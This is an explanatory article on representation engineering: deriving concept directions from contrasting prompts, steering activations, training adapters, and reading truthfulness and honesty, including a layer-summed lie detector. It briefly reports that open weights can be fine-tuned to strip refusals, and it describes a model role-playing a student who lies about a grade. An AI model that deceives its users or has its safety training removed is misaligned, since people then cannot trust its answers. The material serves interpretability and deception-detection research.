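# Steering language models with contrast vectors: truthfulness, safety behaviour and the loss of text quality

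## What happens inside a language model between prompt and answer?

Representation engineering is a set of methods for studying and changing a large language model through the numbers it computes while it runs. A researcher gives the model inputs that differ in one concept, such as an honest statement and a dishonest one, and takes the difference between the resulting numbers as a direction that represents the concept. The researcher can use this direction to measure how strongly the concept is present in a new input. They can also steer the model, which means adding the direction to its numbers during computation to push the output towards the concept. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) set out the approach under that name and tested it on honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and many other concepts.

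Prompting changes a model's input, and fine-tuning (further training) changes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Steering leaves both the input and the weights unchanged, and instead changes numbers that exist only while the model is producing an answer.

### From one token to the next

Language models work on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model is no longer new, but it is a convenient example because its dimensions are public and its basic layout is still the usual one.

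Given the prompt "The capital of France is", gpt-oss-120b looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets back a list of 2,880 numbers. The list for "is" starts out the same in every prompt. By the end of the run, the model has to predict "Paris" from that list, so its 36 layers must add information about France to it.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block gathers information from earlier tokens and passes it to the current one. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms each token's list separately. Both blocks put out a list of 2,880 numbers, and the model adds that list, entry by entry, to what is already there. This running total is the residual stream. With $h$ for the stream, one layer does this:

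$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h'))$$

The formula leaves out the streams of earlier tokens, which the attention block also takes in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll the recursion in *Understanding AI from the Inside* to show that the stream at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. By the end of gpt-oss-120b, there have been 72 additions. In steering, an activation is the list of numbers in the stream for one token at one layer.

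"Norm" in the formula stands for normalisation. As the additions pile up, the numbers in the stream tend to grow, which is why, according to *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024), the model has to rescale them. Modern models do so just before each block, on a copy, and leave the stream itself alone. The common version, root-mean-square normalisation, divides every entry by the root of the average squared entry and then multiplies by learned weights:

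$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)} \cdot \gamma$$

Leaving aside the learned weights $\gamma$, normalisation turns a stream of only two numbers, 3 and 4, into roughly 0.85 and 1.13. A stream of 30 and 40 gives the same result, so only the proportions reach the block. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the spread in magnitudes that a 128-layer model would suffer without normalisation at a factor of $10^{30}$. A factor of about 1.7 per layer is enough to produce this. For steering, normalisation means that a vector of fixed size shifts the proportions a lot when the stream is small and hardly at all when it is large.

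After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final token by one more table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If there were only three candidates, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. A 500-token answer takes 500 rounds, and a steering vector left switched on acts in each one.

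### Perplexity

The same probabilities measure how unexpected a text is. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. This product gets smaller as the text gets longer. Perplexity corrects for length, and is $P^{-1/n}$ for a text of $n$ tokens with total probability $P$.

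Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a pick from four equally likely tokens. If the third token were instead a bizarre one with a probability of 1/2,048, the product would fall to 1/65,536 and the perplexity would quadruple to 16.

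Perplexity depends on the scoring model as well as the text. It can also be misleading, because text that keeps repeating one phrase becomes very predictable and can have very low perplexity. Researchers who study steering therefore often have a person or a second model judge coherence too, meaning how well the text makes sense and holds together.

### Activations as arrows

An activation with two numbers is easier to picture than one with 2,880. On a map, the activation (3, 4) is an arrow that ends three steps east and four steps north of where it starts. By Pythagoras' theorem, its length is 5. A direction is an arrow for which only the heading matters. By convention it has length 1, so due east is (1, 0).

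The dot product of two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (3, 4) and due east, (1, 0), it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, which is how far the first arrow reaches east. The dot product with east is negative for an arrow pointing west, and zero for one pointing due north, because north is at right angles to east. The same calculation works for directions that don't follow the axes. The dot product of (3, 4) with the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 5, the arrow's full length, because the arrow points in that direction.

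In the simplest case, reading a concept from an activation means taking this dot product. Steering adds a direction to the activation. Adding the eastward direction with a strength of 2 changes (3, 4) to (5, 4), so the eastward reading rises from 3 to 5 and the northward reading stays at 4. Projection removes the eastward part entirely and leaves (0, 4).

The push to the east on the flat map can also change concepts it was not meant to affect. If a second concept lies along (0.6, 0.8), for example, the push raises its reading from 5 to 6.2. Real models probably have many such side effects. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*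 (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) warns that a change meant for one concept can therefore alter others and reduce the model's ability and coherence.

### Concepts as directions

All this arithmetic would be idle if concepts did not line up with directions in the first place. The claim that they do is the linear representation hypothesis. The presence of a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and its intensity corresponds to length along that direction. In the strong form, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions and nothing else:

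$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here each $\phi_i$ is the direction for a concept, and each $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that concept for the input $x$. The weak form requires only that some concepts are represented as directions.

The idea is older than today's models. In 2013 researchers found that they could roughly add and subtract the lists of numbers representing single words, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

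In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah calls a representation linear if concepts combine by addition and scaling up a concept's vector makes the concept stronger. He treats the question of whether each concept takes up a single dimension as separate and less important. If a concept has degrees, such as how positive a film review is, the length of its vector can measure how much of it the input contains. For an entity, such as a particular bridge, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets length as a sign of how much evidence the input gives for the entity, or how salient it makes the entity, when the model predicts the next token.

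Researchers dispute whether the hypothesis is true, and the strong form looks wrong, since some models represent the days of the week in a circle. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Lee and colleagues are more critical of how the field uses it. They counted 612 papers that contained the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that a substantial fraction of the work they reviewed assumes the hypothesis to justify its methods. They also point out that the weak form, which covers only some concepts, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a concept that fails the test was not one of them.

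Some researchers recommend stating the model, layer, concept and test data behind every claim about a model's internal representations. The choice of concept alone can change the result. In one experiment on a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, a linear classifier distinguished white pieces from black ones in the activations with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Relabelling the pieces as "mine" and "yours" raised accuracy to 99%. The activations did encode the board state linearly, but by whose pieces they were rather than by colour.

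Lee and colleagues also distinguish between whether a concept can be detected in an activation and whether the model uses that concept to produce its output, two questions that papers often conflate. Steering experiments provide evidence about the second.

The residual stream is a sum, but this does not guarantee that steering will work, as the short technical note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains. A vector added at layer 10 enters the sum there, but it also changes the input to every later block. Those blocks respond through normalisation and other non-linear steps, so the stream at layer 30 is not the old stream plus the vector. Whether steering works therefore has to be tested in each case.

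### Safety training and refusal

A language model trained on a large body of text learns to continue any text it is given, including a request for illicit advice. Developers therefore train it further. For gpt-oss, OpenAI first filtered hazardous material, especially biosecurity knowledge, out of the original training data. It then used deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. The aim was for the model to refuse a wide range of requests and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around this training.

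A language model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer. After a harmful request, a safety-trained model gives high probability to tokens that begin a polite refusal, and the answer continues from there. Safety training adjusts the same weights that handle recipes and Python code, rather than adding a separate filter. The model can still comply when it should refuse, or refuse a harmless request, an error researchers call over-refusal.

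### Who can reach the activations

Recording an activation requires copying the residual stream while the model runs, and steering requires writing to it, so both need access to the model's internals. People who use a hosted model through a website or API normally send text and get text back, while the activations stay on the provider's machines, so only the provider can read or steer them. Bartoszcze and colleagues note that some cruder forms of reading, such as predicting a model's overall performance, work without this access.

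Downloadable weights remove the barrier. The gpt-oss-120b file is 60.8 GiB and runs on a single large graphics processor, and the smaller version needs only about 16 GB of memory. OpenAI warns in its model card that once the weights are out, determined attackers could fine-tune the model to get past its refusals, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. Before the release, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned the model itself and concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber capability. That result is about how much harm an altered model could do, and is no evidence that the refusals would survive the alteration.

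### Whole layers or single parts

One approach to studying a model's internals, mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense, works from the bottom up. Researchers trace circuits, which are small sets of connected components that together produce some behaviour. For example, two attention heads might work together to pick up a pattern from the prompt. The work is slow. Most current methods explain how the model arrived at one particular token, and Barez and colleagues say the methods still handle behaviour that unfolds over many tokens badly. Single neurons are also hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

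Zou and colleagues study the pattern of activity across a whole layer rather than the role of each neuron. They borrow this contrast from neuroscience, where one school explains thought by the connections between cells and another by the joint activity of large populations of cells. They also doubt that circuits could ever fully explain a network, partly because some networks keep working after researchers delete entire layers.

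The two approaches have since moved closer. In recent work, the nodes of a circuit may be directions instead of neurons, and Barez and colleagues treat steering as a branch of mechanistic interpretability, broadly defined. But representation engineering does not explain the mechanism. A researcher may find a direction that moves a model towards or away from refusal, but Barez and colleagues caution that refusal may also be represented by other structures that the method never looked for.

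## How is a concept direction derived from contrasting prompts?

Zou and colleagues derive directions with linear artificial tomography (LAT), a method they modelled on brain scanning. A researcher writes prompts that bring out a concept, records the model's activations on them, and fits a linear model to find one direction in activation space that tracks the concept. Bartoszcze and colleagues call the technique foundational, and the newer methods mostly change where the examples come from or how the direction is fitted.

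### Writing the prompts

LAT treats concepts and functions differently. Concepts are things a model can judge in a text, such as truthfulness or happiness, while functions are things it does as it writes, such as honesty or power-seeking.

The prompt for a concept such as truthfulness starts with a question about how much of the concept a text contains. The text follows, and then the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness is", so the model's next token has to begin a judgement. The texts don't need labels as long as they vary in the concept. When Zou and colleagues tried to read from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, a 2023 Meta model, which of two scenarios was happier, accuracy dropped sharply if they fed in the scenarios without the question.

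For a function such as honesty, the researcher needs two versions of each prompt. The honesty version tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the reference version tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The researcher then adds the same true statement to both as the model's reply. Since the statement is the same, any difference in the activations must come from the instruction.

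### Recording the activations

For a concept $c$ and a set of texts $S$, LAT collects

$$A_c = \{\text{Rep}(M, T_c(s_i))[-1] \mid s_i \in S\}$$

Here $T_c(s_i)$ is the question template filled with the text $s_i$, $\text{Rep}$ returns the activations of model $M$ for every token, and $[-1]$ selects those of the last token. In a model that generates text, each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. The model also predicts the next token from this position, and in this template that token is the judgement itself.

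Zou and colleagues found that the token for the concept word, such as "happiness" near the end of the template, also works well in the middle layers and can be less affected by misleading prompts. When they added a misleading hint to the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the happiness task fell from 79.2% to 67.8% with the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% with the concept word.

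A function runs through the whole reply, so LAT takes an activation at every token of it:

$$A_f^{\pm} = \{\text{Rep}(M, T_f^{\pm}(q_i, a_i^k))[-1] \mid (q_i, a_i) \in S,\ 0 < k \le |a_i|\}$$

The plus sign marks the honest version and the minus sign the dishonest one, $q_i$ is the user's request, and $a_i^k$ is the reply cut off after $k$ tokens. A 20-token statement therefore yields 20 activations under each instruction.

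### Fitting the direction

In a toy model whose activations have three numbers, one true statement might give (3, 1, 0) under the honest instruction and (1, 1, 0) under the dishonest one. A second true statement might give (4, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 2). Subtracting the dishonest activations from the honest ones leaves (2, 0, 0) and (3, −1, 0). The third number, which might track the topic, differs between the statements but not within a pair, so it cancels.

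The average of the two differences is (2.5, −0.5, 0), and this is the difference in means. Its length is √6.5, or about 2.55, and dividing by the length gives the direction $v$ ≈ (0.981, −0.196, 0). A new activation (2, 1, 1) then has an honesty score of

$$2 \times 0.981 + 1 \times (-0.196) + 1 \times 0 \approx 1.77$$

The new activation's score of 1.77 has to be compared with the scores of the original examples. The two honest activations score 2.75 and 3.92, and the dishonest ones both score 0.78, so the midpoint between the class averages is 2.06. The new activation is slightly below that midpoint, on the dishonest side, even though its score is positive. LAT avoids this problem by normalising new activations with the values from the original examples before scoring them.

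Zou and colleagues mostly use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of a plain average. PCA finds the axis along which a cloud of points varies most. They subtract the activations within each pair, scale every difference to length 1, and take the top axis as the direction. For concepts, the pairs can be random, with no record of which text contains more of the concept. For functions, the inputs are

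$$(-1)^i \left(A_f^{+(i)} - A_f^{-(i)}\right)$$

The alternating sign matters because standard PCA begins by subtracting the average of all the points. If every difference ran from dishonest to honest, that step would remove the shift the researcher is looking for. In the toy example, PCA with alternating signs gives (0.99, −0.16, 0), which is close to the difference in means. Without them, it gives (0.16, 0.99, 0), which is at right angles to the correct answer.

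PCA doesn't determine which end of the axis is the honest one, so the researcher still needs a few labelled examples to identify it and to choose the layer. Difference in means needs a label for every example, but those labels also determine the direction's sign. PCA also finds whatever varies most, which may not be the concept. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs gave much lower accuracy because the few texts used happened to vary in some superficial feature, which the top axis then captured.

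One study compared five ways of fitting a direction for utility, meaning how good a situation is for the person in it. It evaluated the directions with three tests. The first used the direction to classify scenarios. The second added or subtracted it while the model continued 250 half-finished scenarios, then used a sentiment classifier to check whether adding it made the continuations more positive. The third removed the direction and measured how far accuracy fell.

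Logistic regression, a standard trained classifier, had the highest accuracy in the classification test but almost no effect on what the model wrote, so it detected the concept without finding a direction that the model uses. Subtracting the activation for the word "Hate" from the one for "Love" gave a direction that could both detect the concept and steer the model. Removing that direction barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that the model also stores the information elsewhere. Difference in means did best across the three tests, and PCA and k-means, a clustering method, were also strong in all of them.

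This result covers only one concept in one model, but it is a good argument for using the simple average when labels are available. Consistent with this, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors tend to steer better when the two classes separate more cleanly along the line between their averages.

### Reading vectors and contrast vectors

The direction derived so far is a reading vector, which the researcher computes once and then uses on every input. Zou and colleagues see this as a drawback for steering, because the vector pushes every activation the same way regardless of the input.

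A contrast vector is an alternative to the reading vector and is computed separately for each input. It is the difference between the model's activations when the same input is run with two opposed prompts, for example one asking for a truthful answer and one asking for an untruthful answer. In the toy example, the contrast vector is (2, 0, 0) for the first statement and (3, −1, 0) for the second, while the reading vector combines the two.

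A contrast vector suits its input better than a reading vector, and it steered more strongly in Zou and colleagues' tests. However, the extra runs more than tripled the computation needed for an answer, and steering several layers means recomputing the vector for each layer in turn. A contrast vector is also not averaged over many pairs, so it can reflect quirks of a single sentence that averaging would remove.

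### Three operations

Given an activation $R$ and a vector $v$, Zou and colleagues use three ways to combine them:

$$R' = R \pm v, \qquad R' = R + \text{sign}(R^\top v)\,v, \qquad R' = R - \frac{R^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

Addition and projection work as they did on the flat map, and subtraction pushes an activation away from the concept. Sign-dependent addition makes a positive score larger and a negative score more negative. The table shows the result of each operation, at a steering strength of 1, on the activations (2, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), the second of which has a negative honesty score.

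| Operation | (2, 1, 1), score 1.77 | (−1, 1, 1), score −1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | (2.98, 0.80, 1), score 2.77 | (−0.02, 0.80, 1), score −0.18 |
| Sign-dependent addition | (2.98, 0.80, 1), score 2.77 | (−1.98, 1.20, 1), score −2.18 |
| Projection | (0.27, 1.35, 1), score 0 | (0.15, 0.77, 1), score 0 |

None of the operations changes the third number, because the direction has a zero there. Projection changes the second number, which might have seemed unrelated to honesty. The sign-dependent version switches at a score of zero, but the midpoint between honest and dishonest examples was 2.06. It therefore makes (2, 1, 1) more honest, even though that activation is on the dishonest side of the midpoint.

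Activations differ in length from layer to layer, so steering strength should be measured relative to their length. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) multiply the unit vector by the average length of the layer's activations. With a strength of 0.5, the vector added at any layer is therefore half as long as the average activation there.

### Training the change into the weights

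In low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), Zou and colleagues train the model to produce the steered activations by itself. This gives much of the effect of a contrast vector without the extra computation for every answer.

Training leaves the original weights frozen and adjusts only small added matrices, called adapters, attached to the attention blocks. "Low-rank" means each adapter is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an adapter of rank 8, the rank used for honesty, has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

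For each training example, a request with its reply, the frozen model runs with a neutral prompt, a truthful one and an untruthful one. The last two runs give a contrast vector $v^c$. LoRRA adds a multiple of it to the neutral activation $r$, and optionally a multiple of a reading vector $v^r$, to get a target. The loss is the distance between this target and the activation of the model with adapters:

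$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert r_{\text{adapted}} - (r + \alpha v^c + \beta v^r) \rVert_2$$

If the neutral activation is (2, 1, 1), the contrast vector is (2, 0, 0), α is 1 and β is 0, then the target is (4, 1, 1). An adapted model that reaches (3.5, 1, 1) has a loss of 0.5. Only tokens in the reply count toward the loss.

In the honesty experiments, Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0, so the reading vector played no part. They trained for 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each, using a general collection of instructions not specifically about honesty. They can then merge the adapters into the weights so that the model runs at its normal speed, but they have to fix the steering strength before training and can't adjust it for each answer.

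### What else gets into a direction

Subtracting one side of a pair from the other cancels only what the two sides share. Suppose the third number in the toy example tracks length, and the honest half of the second pair had been longer, at (4, 0, 5) instead of (4, 0, 2). The normalised direction becomes (0.85, −0.17, 0.51). Adding 3 to the third number of any activation then raises its "honesty" score by 1.52, with no change in honesty.

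Topic can do the same damage on a real model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a small experiment on ten concepts from the steering benchmark *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, and another of equal size took about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. A vector computed from averages scored 0.565 for steering on the natural mix and 0.306 on the skewed one. It had largely become a topic vector, since its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

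The fix is to project the topic component out of the vector itself. This brought the score to 0.583 but required topic labels. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* proposes a method that needs only concept labels, and it reached 0.543.

Reasoning models raise a similar problem. Some researchers derive a vector by contrasting the points where a model moves from one reasoning step to the next with the routine steps in between. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these transitions tend to fall at harder moments, so the vector also carries the problem's subject and difficulty. To correct this, the paper runs the question alone through the model, estimates the directions that carry its content, and projects them out of the vector. It calls this a heuristic because the contamination may not lie in exactly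 those directions.

It is hard to write two prompts that differ only in the intended concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a professional email about quarterly results with a text message to a friend to capture formality, but the two also differ in medium and reader. Its truthfulness pair has one prompt that asks for an accurate summary of an event and another that asks for invented details, so the prompts differ in task as well as truthfulness.

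A contrast vector can also pick up the answer label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies vectors meant to improve a model's judgement of whether one sentence follows from another. If the model's mistakes fall mostly in one class, a vector that contrasts its successes with its failures also contrasts the two labels, and adding it may only push the model towards one answer. Deriving the vector with PCA did not help, and accuracy on the original task fell to 44.2%. The suggested remedies include balancing successes and failures by class, and swapping the labels in the prompt template so that the contrast reflects logical structure.

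The two versions of the honesty template differ only in an instruction to play a part, so the vector may partly represent being told to act dishonestly rather than deciding to deceive. The risk of capturing something other than the intended concept is greater in some other methods. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares prompts that have a prefix with prompts that have none, so any effect of the prefix on the model can end up in the vector.

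Agreement between vectors doesn't show that they have captured the concept. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors from prompts with an instruction converged better (0.98 to 0.99) than those from prompts with a prefilled answer (0.84 to 0.91), but a shared instruction would make vectors agree either way. Text that is the same on both sides of the contrast is much less of a concern. When Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five prompt formats, the resulting vectors had average similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

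Researchers can also test a vector after deriving it. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes three checks on a vector that makes Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT explain things by analogy. Random vectors of the same length left a combined quality score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. Subtracting the vector made analogies weaker. On creative-writing prompts, the vector produced more analogies in slightly longer and still fluent text, so it was not just simplifying the language. These checks are useful, but the comparison with random vectors would not reveal that a vector had captured a topic instead of the intended concept, because a topic vector also has a specific effect.

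*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) tests more directly whether a vector carries one concept or several. It steers answers to many general instructions at three strengths, has a judging model describe each change, and measures how similar the descriptions are. A vector that always frames the subject as a medical condition scores higher than one that does so for some instructions and something else for others.

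### Recursive feature machines

Averaging and PCA search for a linear difference from the start. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in February 2026) uses a recursive feature machine instead. This method first trains a predictor, which can be nonlinear, to detect whether a prompt contains the concept, and then finds the direction that most affects the prediction.

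The predictor, $f$, is a kernel ridge regression. It estimates the label of a new activation from the labels of similar activations, with a penalty that keeps the fit smooth. At each training activation $h_i$, the gradient $\nabla f(h_i)$ points the way in which the prediction rises fastest. The algorithm multiplies each gradient by itself to form a matrix and averages the matrices:

$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\, \nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

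It then uses $G$ to redefine similarity so that differences along influential directions count for more, refits the predictor, and repeats. According to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the last step is to take the principal eigenvector of the best predictor's matrix as the steering vector. This is the direction along which the predictions are most sensitive overall.

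Suppose the gradient is (2, 0, 0) at one example and (−2, 0, 0) at another. Their average is zero, so a method that averaged gradients would find nothing. In the averaged matrix the minus sign disappears, leaving a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the eigenvector is (1, 0, 0). This doesn't show which direction along the vector means more of the concept, so the researcher checks whether scores along it rise or fall with the labels. The result is a single vector of length 1, like those from the other methods, and can be used in the same operations.

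MIT News reported in *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* that the team looked for 512 concepts, ranging from a fear of buttons to a preference for Boston. The algorithm learned the concept "conspiracy theorist" from 100 prompts clearly related to conspiracies and 100 that were not. Radhakrishnan compares the unsupervised search for concepts to fishing with a big net, and his own method to using bait for one species.

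Labelled groups of prompts are easier to assemble than matched pairs, but comparing groups doesn't cancel out shared content the way subtracting one prompt in a pair from the other does. Prompts about conspiracies differ from other prompts in subject matter as well as outlook, and a better predictor will use both differences. However, Beaglehole and colleagues report that their vectors carry over between human languages, which is evidence against the vectors encoding only particular words.

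### Large sets of concept vectors

In October 2026, Scherbakov and colleagues kept the plain difference in means and focused on the examples instead. They began with 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as genuine pursuit of a goal and reward hacking (exploiting the scoring rule without doing the task). A person defined each pair in a sentence or two. Language models then wrote about 2,000 stories per pair, over two million in all, for roughly $500.

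Each story that shows the concept is paired with one that starts from the same set-up, in the same language and genre, but shows the opposite. The stories cover five languages and ten genres to keep any one style out of the vector. Scherbakov and colleagues average the activations over all of a story's tokens after the first 50, rather than using only the last token. They also insist that the pair defines the direction, not the concept alone, so honesty against deception and honesty against tact would give two different vectors.

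In their data, the number of examples a vector needs depends on its use. Vectors built from eight stories on each side already classified new stories well. Given one new story of each kind, the typical vector scored the right one higher 81 to 93% of the time, depending on the model. But two vectors for the same concept, each built from its own eight stories on each side, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. If their errors are independent, more than half of each vector's squared length lies outside the direction they share. With 128 stories on each side, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and vectors built from two halves of the full set had a similarity above 0.99.

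Zou and colleagues typically used between 5 and 128 pairs. Their matched prompts may well need fewer examples than free-form stories, so these numbers don't apply directly to stories. Even a vector that detects a concept accurately can be mostly noise, and steering with it adds the noise along with the concept.

Scherbakov and colleagues also searched real conversations and web pages. For every one of the 1,036 pairs, they found at least one passage that a judging model accepted as a clear example. This test is lenient, because the judge saw only the highest-scoring candidates from samples of 128,000 texts, and one success was enough. It shows that the vectors can detect their concepts outside the invented stories, but it doesn't measure how often a high score is wrong. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high score may come from a neighbouring or correlated direction.

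## Can a direction show whether a model treats a statement as true?

A direction could track either truthfulness or honesty, which are different properties. A model is truthful if it avoids false statements, and honest if its statements match what it treats as true, even when that is wrong. If training has led a model to treat Sydney as the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" is honest but not truthful, while "Canberra" would be truthful but dishonest.

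Zou and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy tests do not distinguish a model that lacks the right answer from one that has it but gives another. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a working test of what the model believes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief as what the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie, and a lie as an assertion that contradicts that belief.

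### Reading truthfulness on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Zou and colleagues used the MC1 version, in which the model has to choose the one correct answer from several. In standard scoring, the answer that the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question counts as its choice.

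Zou and colleagues put each question and answer into their truthfulness template and scored the last token's activation along a truthfulness direction. They could not derive this direction from TruthfulQA's own questions, so they tried three other sources. The first was 50 science exam questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, with 25 more labelled examples to choose the direction's sign and the best layer. The second was five question-answer pairs generated by LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, with five more to choose the sign and layer. The third was the six sample questions from TruthfulQA's standard prompt, each with an added false answer, which they used both to derive the direction and to choose its sign and layer.

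They also asked the model directly to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high". They converted the ratings to evenly spaced numbers from −1 to 1 and averaged them, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gave "High" (2/3) a 60% probability and "Very high" (1) a 40% probability, the answer would score 0.8.

| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B |
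|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| Asking the model | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| Direction from ARC | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% |
| Direction from self-written pairs | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% |
| Direction from sample questions | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% |

For each model, the three sources gave average scores within five points of each other, which is good evidence that the direction isn't an accident of one small set of examples. But the choice of layer matters more than it appears from the table. With the sample questions, the 13B model would have scored 64.2% instead of 54.2% if Zou and colleagues had picked the layer that scored best on the test.

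### Does the gap show dishonesty?

Zou and colleagues conclude that the standard scores are low largely because models knowingly give answers that differ from their internal concept of truth. They suggest that larger models may be less honest, because the results from asking improve with size and the standard scores do not.

The experiment doesn't support a conclusion this strong. Standard scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to several pieces of text, without having it assert any of them. Misconceptions that people often repeat are probable text, so a model can assign a high probability to "it causes arthritis" and still rate it as untrue when asked. The method also adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, so a longer answer tends to lose to a shorter one.

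When asked, the larger models openly rated false answers as false, so they were not hiding their view. For the 70B model, asking alone closed 29.3 of the 39.9 points between standard scoring and the best direction. For the 13B model, it closed 14.4 of 18.3. Only the 7B model's results fit the idea of hidden knowledge better, since asking gained 1.2 points and the direction gained 27.9. But a small model may just be bad at using a seven-step rating scale, which would produce the same numbers.

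The readings also changed, when they shouldn't have, after Zou and colleagues added a line in which the user guesses at random how truthful the answer is. With a direction from ARC this time, the last-token reading for the 7B model fell from 53.9% to 37.9%, a larger relative drop than the one from asking the model (32.2% to 27.3%). As on the happiness task, readings taken at the concept word (here the first part of "truthfulness") fell much less, from 52.0% to 49.2%. The hint may temporarily change what the model treats as true, in which case the direction measures something less stable than a belief.

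Steering towards honesty also raises the standard TruthfulQA score. This shows that these representations influence the choice of answer, but steering towards more careful fact-checking could have the same effect. To show lying, Zou and colleagues would have needed questions that the model answers correctly without pressure and wrongly under pressure, but TruthfulQA provides only one of those conditions.

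### A lie detector from summed layers

For honesty, Zou and colleagues used the vector from the paired instructions to play an honest or a dishonest person. On new examples, it distinguished the two instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then turned it into a lie detector by summing the honesty scores over the middle 20 layers, where reading worked best, and reversing the sign:

$$\text{lie score}(t) = -\sum_{l\,\in\,\text{middle 20}} v_l^\top h_l(t)$$

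Here $v_l$ is the honesty vector for layer $l$, and $h_l(t)$ is that layer's activation at token $t$. The result is a separate score for every token in the answer.

In one demonstration, the model plays a student who got a D− and has thrown out the teacher's gradebook. When asked what it would tell the teacher, the model answers that it would admit to the D−. At the token for the grade, its probabilities are 11.3% for A, 11.6% for B, 37.3% for C and 39.8% for D. The software picks the most likely token, but random sampling would produce a better grade than the true one about 60% of the time. When the user adds that the student can't afford a bad grade, the model claims a B+ and the lie score rises.

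The example is less convincing than it looks because the second answer contains the words "This is a lie", and the model is openly telling the user what it would say to someone else. The detector also responded to the phrase "say that I did better" in the honest answer, where the model only mentions the temptation to lie. Zou and colleagues take this to mean that the detector also picks up activity associated with lying as a topic. In a monitor, such responses would be false alarms, and they would be common in conversations about fraud, fiction or ethics.

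The detector also flagged hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. Zou and colleagues count this in its favour. But a false statement isn't a lie if the model treats it as true, and a detector that flags both lies and mistakes can't distinguish between them. Zou and colleagues gave examples rather than error rates and left a full evaluation to later work.

### What else could the direction track?

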